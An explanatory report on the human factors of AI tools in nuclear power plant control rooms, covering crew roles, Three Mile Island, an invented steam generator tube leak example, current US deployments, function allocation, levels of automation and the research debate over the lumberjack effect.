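# Human factors of AI in nuclear control rooms: dividing the work, explaining the output and testing with operators

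## Nuclear control rooms, their operators and the AI tools now on offer

In the control room of a nuclear power plant, a small group of operators monitors and controls the reactor, the turbine and the equipment between them. Companies and government laboratories are developing artificial intelligence (AI) tools that filter alarms, identify the likely cause of a fault, recommend a procedure or answer operators' questions in plain language. An accurate tool can still fail in use because operators are busy, see the plant only through instruments and may have just minutes to judge whether to believe it. Human factors engineering, the planned process of fitting equipment, procedures and jobs to human abilities and limits, deals with designing for these conditions.

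In this field, an operator is a person licensed or qualified to monitor and control the reactor from the control room. The power industry also uses the word for the company that runs the plant, so a news story about AI "for nuclear operators" may not be about the control room.

### The crew

Boring (2023), in *Human Factors for Advanced Reactors*, describes the conventional American control room, where operators stand at large panels called boards, with alarms at the top, indicators below them and controls at the bottom. Much of the equipment is analogue, and everyone in the room has the same view of it.

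Two operators divide the control boards. The operator at the controls watches the reactor and its cooling circuit, while the balance-of-plant operator looks after the steam, the turbine and the water that returns to be boiled again. A control room supervisor directs both and reads the procedures. A shift manager ranks above the supervisor and is responsible for the whole plant. US crews can also call on a shift technical advisor, an engineer who does not operate the controls but checks the crew's assessment of events. Field operators work elsewhere in the plant, where they turn valves by hand and report what they find.

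The crew coordinates its work by talking. Boring describes a three-way exchange in which the supervisor states the required action, the operator repeats it back and the supervisor confirms that the operator has understood. When an operator has something important to report, the roles are reversed. AI advice on one operator's screen is not part of this exchange until someone reads it aloud.

### From alarm to action

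An abnormal event usually reaches the crew as an alarm, with a lit tile on the boards and a sound. The operator responsible for that panel silences the alarm, announces it and opens the alarm response procedure, which lists possible causes and the readings to check. These checks matter because a failed sensor can set off an alarm, just as a failing pump can. The crew settle on a diagnosis, and the supervisor picks the matching abnormal operating procedure, the written steps for a specified disturbance that has not become an emergency. The steps are read aloud, and after each action the operators check that the plant responds as expected. If the readings keep getting worse, the operators shut the reactor down by hand, unless the automatic protection system does so first. The crew then switch to emergency procedures.

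Emergency procedures in US plants direct the crew largely by symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that they can protect the reactor core before they know the cause. An abnormal operating procedure usually covers one disturbance, so even a careful crew will follow the wrong steps if it misidentifies the disturbance. This risk makes diagnosis aids appealing. A diagnosis aid is software that identifies the likely cause of an abnormal plant state. It is a form of AI decision support, which gives operators information or advice and leaves the decision to them.

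Control room crews must maintain what human factors researchers call situation awareness, which is their grasp of what the plant is doing, what that means and what will happen next. They must also keep their workload manageable. Workload is the demand a task places on an operator's limited mental capacity. Someone answering ten alarms has little attention left to notice a slow drift on another instrument.

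### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows how trained operators can misunderstand what is happening in a reactor. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressuriser. The pressuriser is a tank of water and steam that sets the pressure of the reactor's coolant, and its water level normally indicates how much coolant the system holds. The valve stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

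The panel light that indicated an open valve had gone out, but it tracked the electrical signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. The pipe leading away from the valve was hot, which was evidence that the valve was still open, but the valve had leaked before the accident and the operators attributed the heat to that leak. No instrument measured the depth of water over the core, so they relied on the water level in the pressuriser, which was rising because steam elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

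The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) names inadequate training and poor attention to the display of plant information as direct causes of the operators' failure to recognise the loss of coolant. The design faults it lists include similar alarms with nothing to distinguish them and missing indications of coolant inventory and valve position. The society represents the profession that fixes such faults, so it has an interest in this explanation, though it cites a 1980 evaluation for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

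Afterwards the NRC hired the same society to investigate design shortcomings at commercial reactors nationwide. Plants reviewed their control rooms, added displays that show the main safety readings in one place, introduced the shift technical advisor and rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators respond to symptoms. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share lessons among plants.

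AI would not necessarily have prevented this mistake. Software that relied on the valve signal and the pressuriser level without further checks would have started from the same false picture as the crew, and its agreement might have given them another reason to trust that picture.

### An invented example: a small steam generator tube leak

A pressurised-water reactor has two water circuits. The primary circuit carries heat away from the reactor, under enough pressure to stop the water boiling. Inside each steam generator, this water runs through thousands of thin tubes. Water in the secondary circuit boils around the tubes, and the steam drives the turbine. A crack in one tube lets radioactive primary water into the secondary circuit.

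The plant, crew and software in this example are invented. A steam generator tube begins to leak slightly. Radiation rises in the secondary circuit. The primary circuit is losing water, so the pressuriser level dips and an automatic controller raises the charging flow, which tops up the primary circuit. These changes are small and appear on separate parts of the control boards, and each could have several harmless causes. A diagnosis aid, which does not operate any equipment, analyses the changes together and displays "steam generator tube leak" as the likely cause.

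The aid relies on machine learning. Its developers gave it many examples of faults, mostly simulated because real leaks are rare, and the software adjusted its internal settings until its answers fitted the examples. Automation is a wider term for any machine that does a task a person would otherwise do. The controller that raises charging flow is automation but does not use machine learning. A language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. This lets it answer questions and draft documents, but also produce fluent statements that are false.

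If no tube is leaking but the pressuriser level sensor starts to read low, the controller responds to the false reading by raising the charging flow. The boards now show two of the three signs of a leak, although the true level is rising. The third sign, a rise in radiation, is missing, but a small leak may raise the reading too little to stand out from the monitor's normal scatter. For a leak, the crew must find the affected steam generator, measure the leak rate and perhaps shut down, whereas for a faulty sensor they switch to a healthy one and bring the charging flow back under control.

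An explanation is information about why the AI gave a particular output, in a form the user can check. A display that reads only "Tube leak, 90 per cent" gives the crew nothing to check. If it showed that the AI based its answer on level and charging flow, with radiation unchanged, the crew would know to compare the other level sensors and ask the plant's chemists for a sample of steam generator water.

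### What US plants use in late 2026

The AI that has spread through American plants does less ambitious work than this. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 report in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer that year to bring AI into their operations and that most had accepted. "Operations" here covers the whole running of a plant, and the products on offer deal mainly with its documents.

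The most widely available tool is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. Atomic Canyon (2026), the Californian company that makes it, announced on 18 August that it was available across the North American fleet, to plants belonging to INPO and two other industry bodies that helped to develop it. One of its two working tools answers plain-language questions from technical and regulatory documents and cites the source records. The other searches reports of past plant events by meaning and keyword. Both use a retrieval system trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that NIVA also draws on proprietary material such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment.

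Availability to every member plant does not mean that every plant uses the tools. Atomic Canyon reports that users have begun to see benefits after a six-month pilot, but its announcement gives no error rate, number of users or measure of time saved. A third tool, for troubleshooting, is still in development, with a pilot due later this year. It is the most relevant of the three to control rooms, because guiding someone through a technical problem is much closer to diagnosis than finding a document is.

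Nuclearn, a start-up founded in 2021, sells AI for another part of the paperwork. Workers at a plant file a condition report whenever they find something wrong, and staff must then read each report, judge its importance and send it to the right department. Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* lists tasks that the company's co-founder, Jerrold Vincent, considers well suited to automation, including analysing these reports, planning maintenance shutdowns and regulatory documentation. Nuclearn says it works with more than 65 US partners, according to the *Spectrum* report as cited by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI* ("US nuclear reactors begin to connect to AI"). Mistakes in sorting reports can affect the control room. In the invented plant, a technician might have reported the drifting level sensor a week before it misled anyone,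 and if software had filed that report as minor, the sensor would still have been in service.

Drafting text is the other common use. Southern Nuclear, which runs reactors in the American South, uses Microsoft's Copilot agents in engineering and licensing, as Thubron reports in *Microsoft and Nvidia announce AI partnership to fast-track nuclear power plants*. In a trial, a Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, which normally takes a team four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*.

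A few products deal with reactor physics. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* describes an International Atomic Energy Agency award for ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. Blue Wave AI Labs developed it with Southern Nuclear and Constellation Energy, the owner of the largest US nuclear fleet. Such a forecast can inform the people who plan how to run the core, but it does not operate any equipment.

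All these tools are outside the control loop, which consists of the human and automatic functions that directly affect the state of the plant in real time. IT之家 reports that Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects AI to stay out of decisions about running plants in the long term too, because of the regulation and risk involved. The tools can still affect the loop indirectly, for example when an operator acts on a wrong answer from a search tool.

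### Prototypes and announcements

The exception is PUR-1, a very small research and teaching reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. It produces about as much energy as ten microwave ovens use. Purdue converted it from analogue to fully digital controls in 2019. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how a team there and at two universities adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho. They first used an ordinary automatic control loop. Then they added reinforcement learning, machine learning in which software improves by trial and error against a score, and ran the model in software that simulates the reactor's physics. To smooth out small fluctuations in power, the system calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to Indiana through a cloud service, without anyone at the reactor moving a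 rod by hand.

The reactor's safety controls could override the AI throughout. Given that safeguard, the tiny power output and the narrow task, this was a test of whether remote AI control can work at all. It offers little guidance on handling faults in a commercial reactor, which is roughly a hundred thousand times more powerful. The laboratory's account also describes no test of how operators supervised the AI.

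Purdue University's own account, *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), was published three days earlier and describes different work, in which AI predicts and monitors. The researchers built a digital twin, a simulation that receives live measurements from PUR-1, and used it to test an algorithm that predicted changes in one indicator of steady power with 99 per cent accuracy. In a separate project, they trained models to tell abnormal cybersecurity states from normal ones. Neither experiment put AI in charge of the reactor. Project slides from March by Chatzidakis (2026), PUR-1's associate director, list semi-autonomous control as a goal still to be validated.

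More ambitious projects have only been announced. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia are working towards PROMETHEUS, a demonstration of a reactor that AI would run autonomously.

A research project at Argonne National Laboratory, another government laboratory, most closely resembles the invented diagnosis aid. Engineers there have combined PRO-AID, which diagnoses faults, with generative AI that puts the diagnosis into clear language, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. They want to help operators identify and deal with problems faster.

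## Deciding what the AI does and what operators keep

The designer of an AI tool has to decide which tasks the software does, which the operators do and which they share. Human factors engineers call this function allocation. The designer first asks what in the plant a software error could affect and what would stop it. The answer limits how much authority the tool can have, because software that can move a valve needs far stronger evidence to support its use than software that searches old reports.

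### Placing the tool in relation to the control loop

Bye (2026) is a researcher at the Halden project, an international programme in Norway that studies how people and technology work together in control rooms. His *AI and Operational Boundaries* sorts the possible uses of AI by their place in or around the control loop. The innermost uses are automatic controllers that hold one quantity steady, such as the water level in a tank. Bye cites a chemical-industry example, presented at an NRC conference in 2024, in which a machine-learning agent controlled a tank level because engineers could not use a conventional controller. He writes that the agent worked perfectly after training, and asks what a nuclear plant would need before it could use one.

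Bye's first requirement is confinement, which means restricting what goes into the software and what comes out so that engineers can test it for exactly the job it will do. The NRC defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. Confinement and testing deal with the first two. Bye addresses the third with a separate back-up that works even if the controller fails.

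That back-up is the safety loop, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Engineers protect it with diversity (different kinds of equipment doing the same job), analogue back-ups and formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. The industry has hesitated to put even ordinary digital equipment in this loop, and Bye does not think the loop is ready for AI. He thinks AI could run alongside conventional systems in designs where the safety claim depends on the conventional ones.

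Bye counts human operators as part of the control loop, so the loop also includes software that advises them, including alarm filters, diagnosis aids and computerised procedures. Confinement only partly works for the hypothetical diagnosis aid, because a developer who restricts it to a fixed set of sensors and faults still cannot restrict what a crew does after reading "steam generator tube leak".

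The back-up also covers some of the aid's errors better than others. If the level sensor reads too low and the aid wrongly reports a leak, the crew might add more water to a pressuriser that is already filling. If the protection system reads separate level sensors, it will shut the reactor down before the pressuriser is full, so the error leads only to an unnecessary shutdown. If a tube really is leaking and the aid wrongly reports a sensor fault, the protection system may not help. A small leak may never trigger it, and radioactive water will keep entering the secondary circuit until someone notices. Catching that error requires a different independent check, such as a chemist's sample.

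### Why 94 per cent is too low

Bye gives 94 per cent correct answers as an illustration of what AI developers may consider a good result. In nuclear process control, he puts the expected failure rate at around one in a million, so six errors in a hundred would be about 60,000 times too many.

The two figures measure different things, since a wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it. But even if operators caught 99 of every 100 wrong answers, six in every 10,000 answers would be wrong and go unnoticed, which is 600 times the target. Operators will catch far fewer if they check the aid against the same faulty sensor that caused its error.

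More testing would not easily close the gap either. By a standard statistical rule, engineers need about three million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below one in a million. A computer might be able to run that many for a controller with two or three inputs. But trials of a diagnosis aid would have to represent every fault, at every power level, with every plausible combination of broken instruments, and most of the data would come from a simulator that has its own errors. An aid that is right 94 per cent of the time may still help a crew find a leak sooner, but the plant's safety case cannot depend on the aid being right.

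Bye also separates conventional machine learning from language models. To some extent, engineers can confirm that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, and so treat it much like other software. A language model may invent things. Repeatability makes testing easier but doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, an aid that was not trained on drifting level sensors will misdiagnose that fault the same way every time.

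### Tools outside the loop

The users of maintenance software and document search are mostly engineers, who have time to consider an answer before it affects the plant. Bye therefore expects fewer regulatory obstacles, but he points to two hidden links back to the loop. Bad maintenance advice can leave a latent failure, a fault that stays unnoticed until the equipment has to work. A plant can also move a tool into the loop. The search software now offered to US plants raises few concerns while engineers use it to study past events, but if a plant connected it to live readings and gave its answers to operators, the same code would have to meet much stricter requirements because it would be providing advice inside the loop.

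Bye wants engineers to define operational boundaries first and derive the requirements for each from the risk, whatever technology is inside. He disagrees with a proposal from one session at the NRC's March 2026 conference that AI would "redefine operational boundaries". Operators who cannot see what the software is doing can oversee little of what it does. If a plant intends to rely on human oversight, Bye adds, designers must build that role in from the first day.

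### What people and machines do best

The oldest method of function allocation compares the strengths of people and machines. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives a version of the list in which people are better at recalling relevant information they learned long ago, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgement, while machines respond faster, apply force more precisely and are better at deducing what follows from given rules.

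AI has blurred this division. The list assigns reasoning from particulars to people, but the diagnosis aid does this when it infers from a few odd readings that a tube is leaking. The list also compares people and machines one task at a time, and does not cover how an operator should judge a machine's conclusion.

The NRC's guidance on function allocation still rests mainly on a literature review from 1983. Its staff have repeated the exercise in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025). They first ask whether a task must be fully automatic, for example to keep the plant safe, and whether it can be. Few tasks meet both conditions. Diagnosing a small leak meets neither, because the crew has time to think and the software is not reliable enough, so people and software will have to share the work.

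### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) breaks a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Many designers use this model to divide tasks between people and automation, and they can automate each stage to a different degree. Under the model, designers evaluate a design first by its effect on the people who use it, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

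In the leak example, acquiring information means reading the level, charging flow and radiation instruments. Analysis turns those readings into possible causes. Choosing an action means selecting a procedure, and carrying it out means moving valves and changing flows. The existing charging controller already performs all four stages for one narrow job, and it hides the leak by replacing the lost water.

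The usual scale of authority goes back to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. They wanted to counter the idea that a system is either automated or manual. Their ten levels, paraphrased, would work like this for choosing and starting a procedure:

| Level | What the software does | During the tube leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Operators work from the boards and paper procedures |
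| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every abnormal operating procedure |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Lists the three that fit the readings |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends the tube leak procedure |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | Starts the procedure when the supervisor agrees |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it in time | Starts the procedure after a countdown |
| 7 | Acts, then informs people | Starts the procedure and announces it |
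| 8 | Acts, and informs people if they ask | Shows its actions only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people if its program calls for it | Shows only the actions its designers selected |
| 10 | Acts without regard to people | Runs the procedure with no way for the crew to stop it |

The NRC staff screened 8,729 sources and reviewed 123 papers, which overwhelmingly favoured moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6. At these levels, machines do routine work and people make the decisions, especially where the risk is high. To keep the work manageable, the staff set aside the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 items and relied on the reference lists of the remaining papers to recover what they had missed. Many of the papers also build on the same two models, the 1978 scale and the four stages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 123 independent tests would be.

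### Do the levels help a designer?

Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent about twenty years studying automation in realistic simulators, argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the levels do not predict how professionals will perform in complex workplaces. Most of the experiments behind the predictions tested students on simple laboratory tasks. More data may never settle the matter. They quote a 1985 warning that function allocation methods needed large quantities of human performance data that did not exist and "probably never will".

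They also describe practitioners who tried the levels and gave up on them. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, then found that pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that fit no ranking. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a petroleum engineering workshop in 2014, a software architect whose technical group had studied the levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody did.

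When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, the levels of automation did not resolve their most pressing questions. They needed to decide whether the crew should deal with many small automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one operator should handle the exchange with the software or everyone should be able to follow it. Level 4 on the scale covers both a recommendation on the supervisor's screen and one on a large display that the whole crew can see, although these designs are very different for a crew that coordinates by speaking aloud.

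EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reported that they were replying to David Kaber, an engineering professor whose paper opened a journal's special issue on the subject. Kaber agrees that the experiments conflict. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he defends the levels as handy and as the best human factors researchers can offer designers until there is a replacement. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) calls for more detailed descriptions of how people actually respond at each level, which researchers could use to build finer frameworks for design. Christopher Wickens, one of the three people behind the four-stage model, also supports refining the existing work. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that simplifying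 some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that after 65 years the concept itself is probably at fault, and that a lack of alternatives is a poor reason to keep using it. Their argument is the stronger one on prediction, and no one should approve a control room tool because it is "only level 4". Their case is weaker against using the levels just to describe what a tool does. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the 1978 report was never intended to guide design, but a team that uses its levels has to state what the software will do and when a person can stop it. Two engineers who both say that the aid "supports" the operator may discover that one means level 3 and the other means level 6. The team still has to test with crews to find out which of the two works.

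### The tube leak under three allocations

Suppose the charging flow can replace the leaking water for several hours, and the plant's chemists need an hour to analyse a sample of steam generator water. The plant and these figures are hypothetical.

In the most modest design, the aid ranks possible causes, with a tube leak first, a faulty level sensor second and a leak elsewhere in the primary circuit third. It automates much of the analysis and leaves the choice of action to the crew. The operators need to know which readings would distinguish the three causes, and which faults the aid cannot name because its developers never trained it on them. How quickly they must act depends on the plant's condition, and here they have time to compare the other level sensors and wait for the sample. The main new error is to treat the list as complete. If the real cause is missing, a crew may spend an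 hour eliminating three wrong answers, or accept the one that fits best. Operators may also read a score of 70 as a 70 per cent chance, which it may not be.

If the aid instead recommends the tube leak procedure, it also makes part of the choice. The supervisor now needs to know the procedure's entry conditions, meaning the plant readings that justify starting it, and what its first steps would do if the diagnosis were wrong. For example, if the sensor is at fault, a leak procedure that calls for restoring the pressuriser level will have operators add water when there is already too much. The crew still has hours, but a ready answer on the screen makes waiting for the chemists look like delay, and someone may skip the sample. The aid can also identify the fault correctly and still pick the wrong procedure. If the leak has grown beyond what charging can replace, the crew needs the emergency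 procedures. Showing the ranked causes and the entry conditions next to the recommendation would let the crew see either mistake.

The third design starts the procedure after one minute unless an operator stops it. In that minute, the crew must notice the countdown, know what the first step will do and decide whether to allow it. The sample takes an hour, so they can check the aid only against the instruments in front of them, including the one that may have misled it. They may miss the countdown while answering another alarm, veto a correct action, or stop the sequence halfway and lose track of which valves have moved. An operator may also adjust the charging flow by hand while the software is adjusting it. The spoken exchange between supervisor and operator disappears, because nobody gives an order to repeat back.

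This is level 6, which the literature calls moderate, but that label is misleading when checking takes longer than the window allows. The NRC staff describe level 6 more loosely than the 2000 model does, as a system that acts and informs the operator, who can then intervene within a set time. Under that description, the valve may already have moved when the operator first learns of it.

A small leak gives little reason to accept these risks, since the crew has hours to respond and the software would save minutes. A designer could still automate steps that help if the aid is right and do almost no harm if it is wrong, such as opening the procedure on a screen, calling up the radiation trend and prompting someone to request a sample. Steps that change flows or isolate equipment would wait for an order from the supervisor.

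A burst tube changes how the work should be divided, because the operators must act quickly. In the NRC staff's worked example of a steam generator tube rupture, the reactor normally shuts down automatically, and the operator shuts it down by hand only if the automatic system fails. The operator then isolates the damaged steam generator by stopping its feedwater, closing its steam valves and sending auxiliary feedwater to the others. The procedure specifies these steps, and the staff suggest that automation could take them over while the operator concentrates on the decisions. Natural circulation, in which temperature differences move the water, cools the core without anyone controlling it.

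In dynamic allocation, tasks move between people and software during an event. Every paper in the staff's review that discussed keeping people involved favored this over a fixed division, and most called for the human to control the switch. They differed on what should trigger a switch: the operator's performance, signs of strain such as heart rate, or the number of tasks waiting. Dynamic allocation also requires the crew to keep track of who is doing what at the moment. An earlier NRC study found the agency's guidance inadequate for reviewing how such systems switch and how the operator's role changes when they do.

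### One crew, several reactors

Companies designing small reactors want one crew to supervise several of them, sometimes from a distant control centre. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear*, list the problems that they and their NRC colleagues expect. Operators may act on the wrong reactor or misjudge which mode the automation is in. When site and control-centre staff share responsibility, unclear authority can make people hesitate or give conflicting commands.

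The case for automation is stronger when one crew supervises several reactors, because the crew has less attention for each. If each reactor needs the crew's full attention 1 per cent of the time and the tube leak begins on one of four, the chance that at least one of the other three already needs the crew is about 3 per cent. With twelve reactors, the chance is above 10 per cent. These figures assume that disturbances are unrelated, but a storm or a power grid fault could upset every reactor on the site at once.

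The same scarcity makes some allocations more dangerous. A one-minute countdown on the third reactor is of little use while the crew is dealing with the first, so the AI can no longer treat the crew's silence as consent. A recommendation has to show which reactor it concerns, and the approval button should work only for that reactor. If all the reactors run the same diagnosis software, they share its blind spots, including any faults missing from its training data. A crew that has seen the software succeed on three reactors may also be less inclined to question it on the fourth.

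Designers can also relieve the crew by changing the reactor itself. The NRC's new licensing rule for advanced reactors, 10 CFR Part 53, distinguishes plants that need operators to help control an accident from plants that don't. Morrow and Hughes Green describe function allocation under the rule as a choice among people, automation, passive features such as gravity-driven cooling, and the inherent properties of the design. If each reactor can cool itself for days without help, a crew watching several reactors has time to diagnose a problem slowly and carefully, and may need only a tool that ranks causes. However, a maintenance worker can disable passive features by leaving a valve closed, as the NRC staff note in their review.

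Researchers are still gathering evidence on how crews cope. Since 2018, a group at Halden has studied how licensed operators run small reactors in a simulator. Blackett's *Human in the Loop* lists the group's topics as disturbances on several units, staffing and roles, monitoring and workload, remote operation, and the operator's changing job. Until results settle the staffing questions, a designer has to write down for each reactor who may accept the aid's advice, who may stop it, and what the software does if the connection to the control centre fails.

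## How more automation affects operator performance

Handing more of a task to software should help a crew while the software works. When the software stops or makes a mistake, the crew must take over a job they have not been doing, in a plant they may not have been following closely. This tradeoff affects whether a diagnosis aid should only rank possible causes, or also recommend a procedure or start one.

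Researchers compare such designs by their degree of automation, meaning how many stages of a task the automation covers and how much authority it has in each. An aid that recommends a procedure has a higher degree of automation than one that only ranks causes.

### The lumberjack effect

People benefit from automation while it is correct, but when it fails, their performance suffers more if the degree of automation is higher. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is.

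The prediction is that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but situation awareness also falls and performance suffers more if the automation fails. The loss of awareness would explain the poor recovery, since an operator who has stopped following the readings takes longer to notice a failure and work out what to do.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction with a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 18 earlier studies. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes how they chose the studies. Each study had to vary the degree of automation ("DOA") and measure routine performance on the automated task. It also had to measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before one. The team included workload data where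 it could get them.

The pooled results agreed with all four parts of the prediction. The benefit for routine performance was clear, but the reduction in workload was weaker. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. For the tube leak, this makes ranking causes safer than recommending a procedure, which involves selecting an action.

Few of the 18 studies involved professional operators in complex workplaces. Wickens and colleagues call this an obvious drawback and explain that little data on such operators existed in 2013. Unlike a student with an hour's practice at an unfamiliar task, a licensed crew can draw on years of experience when the software fails, so the pooled results may overstate the harm to the crew's performance.

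A later experiment at Idaho National Laboratory found the same trade-off, again in a simplified task. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) used a mock chemical plant that people with no operating experience could learn to run. In the manual version, participants did everything. In an intermediate version, the software suggested actions and carried out the one the participant chose. In an adaptable version, participants could hand over any of four main tasks and take them back. In a fully automatic version, they monitored the plant and stepped in if necessary.

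More automation improved control of the plant in normal conditions, but led to poorer awareness and poorer control after a fault. The researchers had hoped that the adaptable version would avoid this trade-off. Participants performed better with it than with the intermediate version in normal conditions, but they were no more aware of the plant's state and handled faults no better. This result is disappointing for dynamic allocation, which the papers in the NRC staff's review favoured.

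### A test with licensed crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction in conditions much closer to a control room. They analysed how licensed nuclear crews performed in a full-scope simulator, which models the whole plant and reproduces its control room.

Eight crews of three operators carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. They worked once without automation and three times with a computerised procedure system, set to a different degree of automation each time. In every scenario, a valve failed to close, and the researchers compared how the crews coped.

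The data are older than the paper. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes an experiment run at Halden in 2002 whose design and results match those of the published study. Wickens and colleagues note that the original researchers did not design the experiment to test the lumberjack effect.

| Measure | Predicted effect of more automation | Result |
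|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | Not measured |
| Performance after the valve failed | Worse | No effect found |
| Workload | Lower | No effect found |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |
| Operators' ratings of their cooperation with the automation | Worse | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of how well they stayed involved | Worse | Worse |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems", but the statistics on the slides are less one-sided. The evidence for a rise in awareness was borderline (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05). An F value compares the differences between conditions with the random variation in the data, so a higher value is stronger evidence. The evidence was stronger for differences in the ratings of cooperation (F = 14.69) and involvement (F = 5.12).

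In a rough comparison based on these values, the degree of automation accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in ratings of cooperation, 20 per cent in ratings of involvement and 11 per cent in awareness, after setting aside steady differences between operators. The slides give 0.30 for awareness, which does not fit the F value beside it. The strongest effects in the experiment, on cooperation and involvement, were the two that agreed with the lumberjack effect, but both came from operators' opinions rather than their actions.

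### The objections and the answer

In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important for AI is that the valve failed, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose their automated help or receive bad help. If the help keeps working properly, a higher degree of automation could well make a plant fault easier to manage, so finding no harm would not contradict the effect.

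Researchers disagree about how broadly to define an automation failure, and some would count cases where the automation works as designed but the equipment beneath it is broken. Whichever definition is right, the critics are correct that the experiment did not have the procedure system suggest a wrong step. The equivalent in the invented plant would be to test the diagnosis aid by cracking a tube, when the designer needs to know what the crew does if the aid blames an intact tube.

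They also object that the study did not measure routine performance, a limitation Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge in their paper. Without that measure, it is unclear whether these crews gained anything from the automation that they might later have lost. The omission does not affect the comparison of how crews handled the stuck valve, because that part of the prediction can be wrong regardless of how crews perform in routine work.

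The awareness measure, a questionnaire about which plant readings were important, is harder to defend. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators at Three Mile Island knew the relief valve's position mattered, but believed the valve had closed. The crews also filled in the questionnaire after each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong.

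In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning defend the questionnaire against some of this criticism on the grounds that its scores changed with the scenario and that it had worked well in another Halden experiment. Both points make it likely that the questionnaire measures something real, but not that it measures awareness of the plant's current state. The reported rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, but it is also no evidence that awareness fell.

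Only the operators' own ratings fit the prediction, and Wickens and colleagues criticize Jamieson and Skraaning for giving these ratings too little weight. Professionals often notice that a way of working is fragile before it causes a measurable error, but they may also dislike unfamiliar software for reasons unrelated to safety. A designer who got such ratings in a trial should find out what bothered the crews, but could not conclude from the ratings that the crews would have handled a failure badly.

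With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. If more automation slows three out of four crews in general, a simple count of slower and faster crews would have a one in ten chance of reaching the usual standard of significance, because all eight crews would have to be slower. Jamieson and Skraaning used a more sensitive analysis than a count, but the sample was still small. That may also explain why the ratings showed effects and performance did not. The figures on the slides are consistent with 24 operators each filling in questionnaires, whereas each crew of three produced only one performance result.

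Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusions. They see no reason to dismiss a finding of no effect as uninformative, and suspect any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is too small to matter. They still warn designers that evidence for the effect in complex workplaces is lacking.

The warning is fair, because anyone who uses laboratory results to predict how licensed crews will perform must show that the results apply to those crews. But their experiment cannot show that the effect is absent, because it was too small and its conditions were too unlike a failure of the software itself. A vendor could not cite it as evidence that crews will cope when a diagnosis aid is wrong.

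### Other nuclear experiments

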